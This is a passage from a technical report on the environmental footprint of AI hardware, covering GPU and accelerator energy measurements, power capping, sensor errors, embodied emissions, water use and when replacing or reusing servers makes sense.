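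Combining devices with the cloud looks better, but mostly because the devices run smaller models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million queries, sending easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to a cloud model with 235 billion weights. With a router that was right 80 per cent of the time, energy use was 64 per cent lower than when the large model handled everything. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models. Running them in batches in the cloud would probably save even more.

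The cloud is therefore usually better for long answers, large models and services with many users. A device is better for small, frequent tasks on data that would otherwise have to be sent over a network. For example, a camera that recognises people itself can send a short message instead of continuous video.

These comparisons also assume that people already own the device. Suppose making a phone emits 60 kg and it normally lasts three years. If a new AI feature makes someone replace it a year early, a third of those emissions, 20 kg, are wasted. On a grid that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, that equals the emissions from about 240,000 text prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each. A developer who moves a model onto phones should therefore keep a cloud version for people whose phones can't run it.

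## How much does the hardware change the energy a model uses?

Moving a job to another chip can change its electricity use by a factor of five, while moving it to a cleaner grid leaves that use about the same. The Green Software Foundation advises teams to profile their work and choose the most efficient accelerator. No accelerator is the most efficient for every job, and a newer one is not always better.

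NVIDIA's H100 GPU is rated at 700 watts. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) gives 1,000 watts for its successor, the B200. At full power, the B200 must therefore process tokens 43 per cent faster than the H100 to use the same energy per token.

### Newer GPUs

For *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung and colleagues ran 46 models in 1,858 configurations. The tasks were conversation, problem solving, code completion, chat about images or videos, and image and video generation. They varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, and measured only the GPUs' energy. To compare the H100 with the B200, they set three time limits per task. For each limit, they looked for the configuration of each chip that met it with the least energy.

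| Output | Comparisons in which the B200 used less energy | Median change in energy, H100 to B200 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 63 of 72 | −35% | −82% to +53% |
| Images | 18 of 21 | −15% | −23% to +4% |
| Videos | 11 of 14 | −4% | −8% to +6% |

Much of the B200's advantage with text comes from its larger memory, 180 gigabytes compared with the H100's 80. A large model fits on fewer B200s, so the chips spend less time exchanging data and have more room for large batches. The 82 per cent saving was for a reasoning model with 235 billion weights.

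The H100 sometimes did better when answers had to be fast. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, two H100s could run Qwen 3 30B-A3B in batches of 128, while a single B200 could manage only 64. The two H100s used less energy per token. (Chung and colleagues put the difference at 53 per cent less for the H100s, but the range in their summary implies 53 per cent more for the B200, which would be only 35 per cent less for the H100s.)

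Small models can also leave a B200 underused. Every chip draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power when its circuits are working. If a model is too small to occupy the whole chip, the static power of the idle part adds to the energy for each image or token. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that fits comfortably on one H100, used slightly less energy there than on a B200.

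Sometimes the rest of the server is too slow for the GPU, and a faster GPU would only be idle for more of the time. Before a model can answer a question about a picture, the CPU has to cut the picture into tiles. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, this took so long that batches stayed small even though the GPU had memory to spare. Across three Qwen models, questions with images took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text alone, and questions with videos took 1.3 to 15 times as much.

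The energy used to generate images and videos depends far more on the model and its settings than on which of these two chips runs it. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion weights, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps instead of 28. Energy per video ranged from 26,000 to 1.16 million joules.

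The number of chips also affects the energy used per token. One H100 could run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with at most 64 requests at a time. Adding a second raised that limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68 per cent. One B200 could already handle 3,072 requests, so a second only increased energy use. When Chung and colleagues kept the batch size the same, adding GPUs raised the energy per token in every B200 comparison and in 93 per cent of the H100 comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports the same effect on the Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer. With 64 requests at once, two linked Sparks typically used 18 or 19 per cent more GPU energy per token than one.

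An operator should buy a newer GPU for its memory or speed only if the workload will use them. Replacing H100s that still work also adds the emissions from making the new chips.

### TPUs and other accelerators

Several companies make accelerators that are not GPUs. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured how much power some of these draw while running Llama 3.1 8B, as a share of their rated power:

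| Accelerator | Idle | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| Gaudi, first generation | 30% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% |

The Cerebras chip is the size of a dinner plate and stores a model's weights in on-chip memory. It generated each token in 23 per cent of the time an H100 took. But *Token Arena* (2026) lists its rated power as 23 kilowatts, so it would draw about 18 kilowatts when idle. Golden and colleagues calculate that it matches a cluster of 32 H100s in energy per token when it is busy 34 per cent of the time. A service with too little traffic to keep it that busy would use less energy per token with the GPUs.

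There is no equivalent measurement for Google's TPUs. Golden and colleagues could rent a TPU v5e and time its responses but could not measure its power draw, so they estimated its energy use with a model based on published specifications. In that model, TPUs are competitive with H100s and MI300Xs at large batch sizes. This is weak support for Google's advice to choose TPUs, and customers who rent them cannot easily check that advice.

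*Token Arena* also bases its energy estimates on rated power. Assuming that a chip draws its full rated power would greatly overestimate the energy used in decoding. An H100 that decodes at 55 per cent of its rated power, for example, would appear to use 1.8 times as much energy as it does.

### Clock speeds and power limits

An operator can also change how much energy a chip uses without replacing it. The clock sets how many steps per second the chip's arithmetic circuits take. Dynamic power is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If voltage falls in step with the clock, dynamic power falls with the cube of the clock speed. The energy for a task is

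energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

Suppose a chip has 100 watts of static power and 300 watts of dynamic power at full speed, and a task takes one second. Lowering the chip's clock speed makes the task take longer if arithmetic limits it, but not if memory limits it, as in most decoding, because the memory has its own clock.

| Clock speed | Power | Energy if arithmetic is the limit | Energy if memory is the limit |
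|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 W | 400 J | 400 J |
| 70% | 203 W | 290 J | 203 J |
| 55% | 150 W | 273 J | 150 J |
| 25% | 105 W | 419 J | 105 J at best |

The task limited by arithmetic uses the least energy at 55 per cent of full speed. Below that, the longer running time adds more energy than the lower power saves, and at 25 per cent the whole saving is gone. A task limited by memory can run slower, but only until the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic.

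*GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-14B on A100 GPUs at clock speeds from 210 to 1,410 megahertz and found that intermediate speeds used the least energy. For prefill, the minimum was at about 950 to 1,050 megahertz. When the researchers replayed real chat traffic at five requests a second, the minimum was at about 750 megahertz, where energy use was 47 per cent lower than with NVIDIA's default setting. Energy use rose again at lower speeds. They also built a controller that adjusts the clock while trying to keep answers on time, which cut energy use by up to 34 per cent.

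Many data centres use a power cap instead, which slows the chip only when its power reaches a set limit. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested caps of 280 to 700 watts on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. They ran five models with about 4 billion weights each. In most decoding tests, the GPU drew 147 to 292 watts, so even the lowest cap had almost no effect.

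Fixing the GPU's clock at 780 megahertz, instead of the maximum of 1,980, cut decoding energy by 21 to 32 per cent for answers of about 1,000 tokens. In most cases, this slowed token generation by at most about 1 per cent. Even a modest reduction in clock speed is worthwhile, since settings above 1,590 megahertz raised power by about 9 per cent and added almost no speed.

The saving from a slower clock shrinks when large batches produce long answers. With 16,000 tokens per answer and at least 16 requests at once, the two models with ordinary attention needed a clock speed of 1,590 megahertz to stay within 5 per cent of full speed, and saved less than 10 per cent. Ma and colleagues ran the tests without CUDA graphs, so for short answers the GPU was idle more than half the time while it waited for instructions. A slower clock used up some of that idle time. The main serving programs normally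 use CUDA graphs, so the saving in practice is probably smaller.

Power caps do have an effect when the GPU is busy. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3 8B with the largest batches that ran reliably. The table gives tokens per second per GPU:

| Power limit | H100 | H200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 781 | 572 | 961 |
| 300 W | 1,473 | 1,255 | 1,145 |
| 400 W | 1,833 | 1,804 | 1,400 |
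| 500 W | 2,028 | 2,064 | 1,617 |
| 700 W | 2,191 | 2,418 | 1,824 |

(The MI300X drew more power than the two lowest limits allowed, so its results there look better than they should.)

The H100 produced the most tokens per joule with its power limit set to 300 watts. If it drew exactly its limit, it used 0.26 joules per token at 200 watts, 0.20 at 300 and 0.32 at 700. But it was a third slower at 300 watts than at 700, so an operator with steady traffic would need 50% more GPUs to do the same work. The H200 was most efficient at around 400 watts for most tasks.

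The ranking of the chips also depends on the power limit, since the H100 was faster than the H200 at 300 watts but slower at 700. The MI300X was slower than both from 300 watts up, although its specifications match or beat theirs. *AI Application Benchmarking* attributes this mainly to less mature software, so the gap may narrow without any change to the chip.

### Differences between identical chips

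Two GPUs of the same model can also perform differently. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports over 18,800 hours of data from more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large computing clusters, each with only one model of GPU. Performance varied by 8 per cent on average and by 22 per cent at most, and some GPUs were up to 1.5 times slower than the median.

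The cause is partly manufacturing, which leaves some chips needing more power than others at the same clock speed. Those chips reach their power limit sooner and have to slow down. Sinha and colleagues compared two GPUs running at the same temperature and close to their 300-watt limit. One settled at 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, and the slower one took 8 per cent longer to multiply the same matrices. They did not report energy, but at equal power an 8 per cent longer run uses about 8 per cent more energy.

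The 22 per cent figure comes from training an image model on four GPUs at a time. When GPUs work together, the fast ones wait for the slowest and draw power while they wait. A memory-limited program varied by only 1 per cent.

More recent measurements show less variation. For *ClusterBench* (2026), Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues repeatedly ran one matrix multiplication on 304 A100s and 384 H100s at a German computing centre. Speed varied by up to 5 per cent between chips and by less than 1 per cent between runs on the same chip. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Ujeniya and colleagues left out the fastest and slowest 5 per cent of results, while Sinha and colleagues included a wider range of them.

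In a memory-limited test, speed varied by less than 0.05 per cent between chips, because they never reached their power limit. Decoding should therefore take almost the same time on any healthy chip of the same model. But the A100s' power varied a lot in that test, so their energy use probably did too.

The values a chip processes can affect its energy use more than the choice of chip. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022), an A100 GPU multiplied large matrices of the same size but with different contents. It drew about 239 watts when every element in a matrix had the same value and 398 watts when the elements were random, an increase of 67 per cent. It was also 4 per cent slower with random elements, so each operation used about 74 per cent more energy.

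Transistors use energy when they switch between 0 and 1, and repeated values cause less switching. The test ran a scientific calculation, not an AI model. A model's weights already vary, so two ordinary prompts are unlikely to differ in energy use by close to 67 per cent. But a company that tests a chip with matrices full of zeros will underestimate the power the chip needs for real work.

### Errors in built-in power sensors

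Most published energy figures for GPUs come from sensors on the GPU's circuit board. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested these sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds.

Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds, then 100 watts for 75, and repeats this cycle. Its average power is 175 watts, but the sensor could report 400 or 100, depending on when it measures. Yang and colleagues ran the same third-of-a-second program four times on an A100 and got readings from 80 to 200 watts.

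Repeating a program does not make its energy measurement more reliable if its timing matches the sensor's, because the sensor then samples the same part of the program each time. In one such test, the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. Inserting short pauses, so that the sensor sampled different parts, brought this below 5 per cent. Some settings also report an average over the past second, so the reading from a short test partly reflects the power the GPU drew before the test began.

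Researchers have found ways to reduce these errors. *Kareus* (2026) repeats each piece of work for five seconds, then lets the GPU cool for another five, because a hot chip draws more power. Vellaisamy and colleagues used the GPU's running total of energy instead of its power readings, but not every chip keeps such a total. According to *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026), NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in the Spark, has sensors for temperature and clock speed but no energy counter.

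Running a test for longer doesn't correct for a badly calibrated power sensor. Yang and colleagues found errors of about 5 per cent in either direction, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700, whereas NVIDIA lists an error of 5 watts in its documentation. The percentage error stays nearly constant on any one card, so a before-and-after test on the same card usually shows correctly whether power went up or down.

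Comparisons between cards are less reliable than comparisons on one card. If one sensor reads 5 per cent too high and another 5 per cent too low, two GPUs drawing the same power will appear to differ by more than 10 per cent. A claimed saving of 3 per cent is therefore believable from repeated tests on one card, but not from one test on each of two cards. The B200's 4 per cent median saving on videos could also be sensor error, but its 35 per cent saving on text is much too large for that.

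### Fast swings in power

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. If 10,000 H100s dropped from their rated 700 watts to 140 watts when idle, demand would fall by 5.6 megawatts in a fraction of a second and return just as quickly. A grid has to keep supply and demand equal at every moment, and most power stations cannot adjust that fast.

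The data can add to the swings in power. Bhalachandra and colleagues point out that a calculation may begin with matrices of zeros that gradually fill with varied numbers, which raises power on all its chips together. Spreading the job over many racks evens out the load on each rack, but the chips then have to communicate over longer distances.

Operators can smooth swings in power demand with batteries, or by limiting how quickly GPUs change their power draw. They can also run meaningless calculations on waiting GPUs to keep demand steady, but this wastes electricity. Power caps are useful even where they save little energy, because they limit the peaks the electricity supply has to handle.

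### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare the energy that B200s and H100s use to run a chatbot, an operator has to keep the model, number format, prompts, answer lengths and time limit per token the same on both. The batch size and number of GPUs should be free to differ, as they were in Chung and colleagues' tests. Forcing both chips to use the H100's batch size would remove the benefit of the B200's larger memory.

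The test should follow the chatbot's real traffic, including quiet hours, because accelerators differ so much in idle power. Both chips should run the same up-to-date serving software under their production power limits. The operator should also test several cards of each type at their normal working temperature, preferably measuring power with an external meter.

The measurements have to cover the same parts of the server, because GPU readings alone don't reliably predict its total energy use. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), predictions of a whole system's energy from GPU readings alone were wrong by 28 to 44 per cent on average. The operator should also repeat each test to see how much the results vary. The benchmarks in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* varied by 2 to 4 per cent from run to run, and the paper draws no conclusions from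 differences smaller than that.

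## What do making, cooling and replacing AI hardware cost the environment?

Making an accelerator causes emissions, uses metals and water, and leaves toxic waste before the chip reaches a data centre. A carbon score covers only the emissions. Keeping hardware in use for longer, as the Green Software Foundation advises, delays the manufacture of a replacement, but a newer chip often needs much less electricity for the same work.

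### How do researchers estimate the emissions from making a GPU?

A chip factory etches circuits onto discs of silicon and cuts the discs into rectangles called dies. The emissions from a die depend on its area and on the manufacturing process. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, calculate them as

emissions per cm² = (factory electricity × carbon intensity + materials + gases) / yield

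The emissions from making faulty dies are divided among the working ones, whose share of production is called the yield. Many of the gases used in chipmaking warm the climate far more than CO2 does. Finer circuits generally cause more emissions per square centimetre. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) use 1.2 kg per square centimetre for NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, and 1.8 kg for the H100.

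The other large item is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips next to the main die. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, add a fixed amount for the circuit board, heat sink and casing:

emissions = die area × 1.97 kg/cm² + memory × 1.84 kg/GB + 33.4 kg

For an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, this gives

8.15 × 1.97 + 80 × 1.84 + 33.4 ≈ 197 kg

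(Morand and colleagues report 225 kg, but their figure for memory corresponds to 96 gigabytes.)

Manufacturers usually publish a card's memory capacity and often its die area, though Morand and colleagues could not find die areas for NVIDIA's B200 and B300. Researchers have to model almost everything else. The 1.97 kg in Morand and colleagues' formula comes from Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, whose circuits are much coarser than the H100's. Researchers can take a card apart instead, but a new model of card costs between €10,000 and €30,000, according to an article by the French research organisation CNRS.

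NVIDIA has published carbon footprints for some of its recent products. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* covers a board with eight H100s, from raw materials to final assembly. The consultancy WSP made the calculation and a third party reviewed it. The total is 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per GPU including its share of the board. Three estimates for the same GPU differ widely:

| Part of an 80-gigabyte H100 | Cao and colleagues | NVIDIA | Formula of Morand and colleagues |
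|---|---|---|---|
| Main die (for NVIDIA, all logic chips) | 15 kg | 42 kg | 16 kg |
| Memory | 19 kg | 68 kg | 147 kg |
| Board, heat sink and other parts | not counted | 53 kg | 33 kg |
| Total | 34 kg | 164 kg | 197 kg |

The estimates for memory differ by a factor of almost eight, so memory is where better data would help most.

A server also contains processors, ordinary memory, disks and power supplies. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede estimate 1,200 kg for a large server without GPUs, plus 89 kg for each extra terabyte of solid-state storage. In *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers*, Thapa Magar and Thakkar (2026) allow only 193 kg for everything in an AI server except its accelerators, though their server has less memory and one processor instead of two.

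Constructing the data centre building also produces emissions. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede use an estimate of 1,829 tonnes for a one-megawatt data centre, rising to 2,400 tonnes with 20 years of maintenance. One megawatt can power about 100 servers with eight GPUs each, so over 20 years the building adds more than a tonne per server per year. That is nearly as much as a server with 5,000 kg of embodied emissions adds each year if it lasts four years. The Software Carbon Intensity formula leaves the building out because its embodied term covers only hardware.

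### What have the life-cycle studies found?

The most detailed independent study of an AI accelerator is *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), which examines NVIDIA's A100. The researchers took a 40-gigabyte card apart and used hot sulphuric acid to expose some of the smaller chips and measure them. They also ground up and dissolved most of the card's parts to identify the metals in them. Making the card emitted 127.6 kg of CO2 equivalent, 82 per cent of it from the main chip and its memory. Air freight and disposal brought the total to 141 kg.

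| Study | Hardware | Stages counted | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | One A100 | Raw materials to disposal, without use | 141 kg |
| ADEME, the French environment agency | Eight types of card | Raw materials to disposal, without use | 60 to 150 kg each |
| Morand and colleagues | 174 NVIDIA workstation cards, 2013 to 2024 | Raw materials to finished card | From about 50 to about 200 kg each |
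| NVIDIA | Board with eight H100s | Raw materials to assembled board | 1,312 kg |

The ADEME study, *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l’intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), extends the A100 work to cards including the L4, a small inference GPU, and the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU. For the A100, the detailed analysis changed the carbon estimate by less than 2 per cent but raised the estimate for metals by up to 33 per cent. Data that are good enough for a rough carbon estimate can therefore be poor for estimating other impacts.

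These studies are not fully independent of each other. Lees-Perasso and Ekchajzer worked on both the A100 study and the ADEME report, and Morand and colleagues took ADEME's figures for memory and for the rest of the card. Morand and colleagues' formula gives 123 kg for the A100 and ADEME gives 126 kg, but because of this overlap, the agreement is only weak evidence that either figure is right.

The fourfold rise that Morand and colleagues found between 2013 and 2025 also depends on their assumption that a square centimetre of memory always holds the same number of gigabytes. They had no data on how memory density has changed. Recent cards have far more memory than older ones, but their memory chips are also denser. If density has doubled and making a square centimetre still causes the same emissions, the H100's memory accounts for 74 kg of emissions instead of 147, and the whole card for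 123. Emissions per card have probably risen, but less than fourfold.

Using sales data, Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 698,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million.

Google's study of its own TPUs, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), covers greenhouse gases from raw materials to disposal. Falk and colleagues call its data the most comprehensive published on making AI hardware, because Google could use its own production data and its suppliers'. They are more critical of NVIDIA's summary, which gives too little detail for others to repeat the calculation.

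### Why do estimates of the embodied share differ so much?

Estimates of manufacturing's share of an AI system's emissions range from about 10 per cent or less to over 60 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how much electricity the hardware uses and how clean that electricity is. The table keeps the A100's manufacturing emissions at 141 kg and changes only the conditions of use. The first two shares are from Falk and colleagues, and the others are calculated from their power figures.

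| Use of the A100 | Embodied share |
|---|---|
| Three years at full power in Iowa | 3% |
| Three years at full power in France (90 g/kWh) | 13% |
| Three years in France, idle half the time | 20% |
| Three years at full power on a 20 g/kWh grid | 40% |
| One year at full power on a 20 g/kWh grid | 67% |

An idle GPU uses less electricity than a busy one, but the emissions from manufacturing it are the same. Idle time therefore raises both the embodied share of its total emissions and the emissions per hour of useful work. Thapa Magar and Thakkar cite evidence that inference servers compute for only about 40 per cent of the time.

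The results also depend on what a study counts. Falk and colleagues count one card and its electricity. Including cooling and other overhead would raise the operational emissions, and including the rest of the server and the building would raise the embodied emissions.

Companies that count purchased renewable electricity as clean calculate a much higher embodied share. In 2022, researchers at Meta used this method and estimated the share at about half for large machine-learning tasks. Falk and colleagues point out that the Meta researchers had no data for AI accelerators and instead used the footprint of an Apple computer with two AMD graphics cards. If a company reports its electricity as having no emissions, the embodied share is 100 per cent, however efficient its software is.

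A high manufacturing share of reported emissions can mean that the electricity is clean, that the hardware is idle or short-lived, or that the company has bought renewable energy certificates. Publishing both manufacturing and operating emissions in kilograms is more useful.

### Metals, toxic pollution and waste

The heat sink, a block of metal that carries heat away from the chip, causes only 3.8 per cent of the emissions from making an A100 card. But it is almost entirely copper, and mining and refining copper release toxic substances. Falk and colleagues attribute 91 per cent of the card's manufacturing impact on cancer to the heat sink, and 80 per cent of its use of scarce metals, which they weight by scarcity and express as an equivalent amount of antimony. Reducing emissions from the main chip would hardly affect the cancer impact or the use of scarce metals.

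Running AI on cleaner electricity doesn't remove the environmental harm from making the hardware. Falk and colleagues estimated the impact of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on A100 GPUs in Iowa, using leaked figures for its training time. The electricity caused about 97 per cent of the greenhouse gas emissions. Making the GPUs caused 94 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity, 81 per cent of the nutrient pollution in fresh water and 71 per cent of the use of scarce metals.

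Other parts may matter more in a whole server. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that making GPUs and memory accounted for most of the embodied impact of developing the Moshi speech model, but power supplies were an important source of the impact from metal use. Morand and colleagues' formula cannot show whether newer cards need more metal, because it assigns nearly all the metal to the fixed part of the card.

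What happens to discarded cards is even less certain. For one A100 card used in France, disposal accounted for at least 35 per cent of the toxic impact on freshwater life. The databases behind this estimate cover only legal disposal, so the true impact is probably higher where people burn or dismantle electronics without protection.

AI hardware also leaves data centres quickly. Derreumaux, Bordage and Alfonsi (2025) of the French association Green IT estimate that AI servers last one to three years, compared with seven for ordinary servers. Cao and colleagues say a GPU usually stays in a data centre for around three years, in line with its warranty. They also cite a figure of more than 3 million data-centre GPUs shipped by NVIDIA in 2023. If each weighed 1.5 kg, like an A100, the cards alone would total more than 4,500 tonnes. Many are resold before they become waste.

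Using cards for longer and at higher utilisation reduces metal use and toxicity, because the same work then needs fewer cards. Keeping an A100 for four years instead of three cuts the manufacturing impact per hour of use by a quarter, while replacing it after one year triples that impact. But Falk and colleagues warn that constant heavy use heats the chips and may shorten their lives.

### Where does the water go?

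Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. In contrast, water that a power station takes from a river and returns is still available downstream, though warmer. Statistics on water use therefore need to separate consumption from withdrawal.

Power stations consume water too. Those that burn fuel or use nuclear energy often evaporate it for cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it from their surface. The total for a data centre is

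water per kWh of computing = water evaporated on site + PUE × water per kWh of electricity

Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose a data centre can choose between evaporative cooling and a sealed system that evaporates nothing but needs more electricity. In this invented example, generating a kilowatt-hour consumes 2 litres of water and emits 350 grams:

| For each kWh of computing | Evaporative cooling | Sealed cooling |
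|---|---|---|
| Water evaporated on site | 1.5 litres | 0 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Water consumed for electricity | 2.2 litres | 2.6 litres |
| Total water | 3.7 litres | 2.6 litres |
| Emissions | 385 g | 455 g |

The sealed system consumes 30 per cent less water, but its emissions are 18 per cent higher. If it ran on wind power, it would have almost no drawback in water use or emissions. A company that publishes only the water evaporated on site would report a water saving of 100 per cent.

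Chip factories also need large amounts of very pure water. In the GPT-4 estimate by Falk and colleagues, electricity accounted for 86 per cent of water use, and most of the rest came from manufacturing. The estimate excluded data-centre cooling water because it was limited to the GPU card.

Developers have little data on water use. *Green AI*, the review from Potsdam, found that cloud providers' tools often omit it. The Green Software Foundation is therefore developing Software Water Intensity, a score for water consumption per unit of useful work. The foundation's *Measure the Water Footprint of Your Software* lists three sources to count: cooling, electricity generation and hardware manufacture.

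A water score would reveal effects that the carbon score misses. Moving a job to a region with hydroelectric power lowers its carbon score but may raise its water score. Where the water comes from also matters, since a litre is harder to spare in a desert than in a rainy region. The Foundation plans to use two measures, one in plain litres and one adjusted for local scarcity. For example, 2 litres with a scarcity factor of 10 would count as 20, while 5 litres with a factor of 0.5 would count as 2.5.

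Nobody can apply the specification yet. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Water Intensity (SWI)* (2026) gives its launch date as 28 May 2026. In November it was a "pre-draft", the second of seven stages listed in the Foundation's *Building Standards Through AI-Facilitated Consensus*. The working group had not decided how to count the water used to generate electricity, which may well be the largest part of software's water use. A general standard will come first, followed by extensions for AI and hardware. The Foundation has also started a handbook of water data, which records what each cloud provider reports and what is missing.

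### When does replacing a server reduce emissions?

Green software advice favours keeping old hardware, but AI operators replace accelerators quickly, partly to save electricity. Which course emits less depends on how long the electricity savings take to make up for manufacturing the new device:

break-even time in years = embodied emissions of the new device / (electricity saved per year × carbon intensity)

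Suppose a new server takes 1,500 kg to make, roughly NVIDIA's figure for eight H100s plus Thapa Magar and Thakkar's for the rest of the machine. If it saves 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the calculation is

350 g/kWh: 1,500 kg / (5,000 kWh × 0.35 kg/kWh) ≈ 0.9 years

20 g/kWh: 1,500 kg / (5,000 kWh × 0.02 kg/kWh) = 15 years

On the first grid, the new server saves enough emissions within a year to make up for those from its manufacture. On the second, it would probably be obsolete long before it did so. The formula leaves out the emissions from making the old server because replacing it can't undo them.

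Replacing a busy AI server can save much more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year. An eight-GPU server that draws 8 kilowatts all year uses about 70,000 kilowatt-hours. A successor that did the same work with 35 per cent less electricity, the median saving Chung and colleagues measured for text on NVIDIA's B200, would save about 24,500. Even if making the successor emitted 3,000 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, the electricity saved would offset those emissions in about four months on a grid that emits 350 g/kWh, but would take about six years on one that emits 20 g/kWh.

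Buying a more efficient server reduces emissions only if the old one stops running or replaces a less efficient machine elsewhere. An operator who keeps running both adds emissions, even though the fleet's average efficiency improves.

Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede simulated 20 years of server replacements at scientific computing centres, assuming that new hardware becomes 17 per cent more efficient each year. More frequent replacement lowered emissions in Taiwan, where generating electricity emits 642 g/kWh, but in northern Sweden, at 17 g/kWh, the best interval was around ten years. Their model covers servers without GPUs. AI servers use more electricity per kilogram of embodied emissions, so their best replacement interval is probably shorter.

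Operators can sometimes replace one part instead of a whole server. Thapa Magar and Thakkar simulated adding memory modules that can do some of a model's arithmetic. The modules raised a server's embodied emissions by at most 2.5 per cent. They cut its total emissions by up to 12 per cent for models that only read text or images, and by up to 4 per cent for models that write text. Operators could replace worn-out modules and keep the GPUs.

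A new card may quickly save as much carbon as its manufacture emitted but take far longer to offset its other impacts. In the GPT-4 example, electricity caused at most 6 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity over three years. A new card that took as much copper to make as the old one and used 35 per cent less electricity would need well over a century to avoid as much toxicity as its manufacture had caused. Frequent replacement on a coal-heavy grid therefore reduces carbon emissions but increases mining and toxic pollution.

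### Can discarded GPUs run a large model?

To test the case for reuse, Cao and colleagues built a cluster from second-hand parts, including 128 V100 GPUs, processors, memory and circuit boards, and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024, and by March 2026 the same parts cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s.

One of the models was Llama 3.1 70B, which is far too large for a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory. Cao and colleagues wrote their own serving program, which gives each GPU one or more of the model's 80 layers. Each GPU passes its result to the next, while earlier GPUs start on other requests. This suits the V100's slower connections because it needs much less communication than splitting every layer across several GPUs, as most serving programs do.

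The cluster worked, but it used far more electricity per token than the B200s. The table gives grams of CO2-equivalent per million tokens for requests with long prompts and short answers. The V100 column leaves out the emissions from making the old cards, while the B200 column includes manufacturing emissions, spread over five years.

| Electricity | New B200 server | Discarded V100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
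| China's average grid (584 g/kWh) | 24.6 g | 985 g | 40 |
| US average grid (393 g/kWh) | 15.3 g | 610 g | 40 |
| Chinese wind farms (10 g/kWh) | 0.61 g | 16.9 g | 28 |

If the old cards' manufacture is also counted, the ratio on wind power rises to 76. The gap was smaller for requests with short prompts and long answers, where the V100s' emissions were about 16 times the B200s' on the Chinese grid.

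Cao and colleagues conclude that old GPUs are a good option where electricity is clean, but their figures support this more for cost than for carbon. The V100s on wind power emitted slightly more per token than the B200s on the average US grid. A new B200 server on the same wind power would have emitted far less, even counting its manufacture. If making that server caused five times the emissions Cao and colleagues assumed, the V100s would still emit 12 times as much per token as the new server.

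The electricity figures imply that each V100 drew about 72 watts in every test, a quarter of its rated 300, so Cao and colleagues probably calculated the energy from a fixed wattage instead of metering it. If the cards drew more, or if that wattage excludes the host computers, the gap is wider. The reported speed of the 128-GPU cluster is also exactly eight times that of a 16-GPU group, which suggests that the team scaled it up from a smaller test.

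The case for keeping newer GPUs is much stronger. By the same figures, an H100 server that already exists emits about 0.56 grams per million tokens on wind power with long prompts and 1.07 with long answers. A new B200 server emits 0.61 and 0.91, including manufacture. Cao and colleagues also tested the H100 with older serving software, so its figures are probably too high. An operator with clean electricity therefore has little reason to replace working H100s to save carbon, and saving metals is a good reason to keep them.

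The used hardware was more reliable than one might expect. Cao and colleagues stress-tested the GPUs before installing them and kept 10 per cent more than they needed. Over a year they recorded 58 incidents, 50 of which needed only a reset or restart. In the other eight, five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU failed. They calculate a device failure rate of 6.25 per cent by dividing all eight failures by the number of GPUs, but fewer than 1 per cent of the GPUs failed.

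Spare GPUs use electricity if they stay switched on, and staff have to find and repair faults without the manufacturer's support. A failure disrupts training more than inference, because the operator may have to return to the last saved version of the model and repeat the work since then. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend old GPUs mainly for inference.

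## What does a score per token or per request leave out?

SCI for AI's unit for language models is one token processed. This works reasonably well for a chatbot that reads a short question and writes a short answer, but less well for a coding agent, which sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step.

### Context that agents read again

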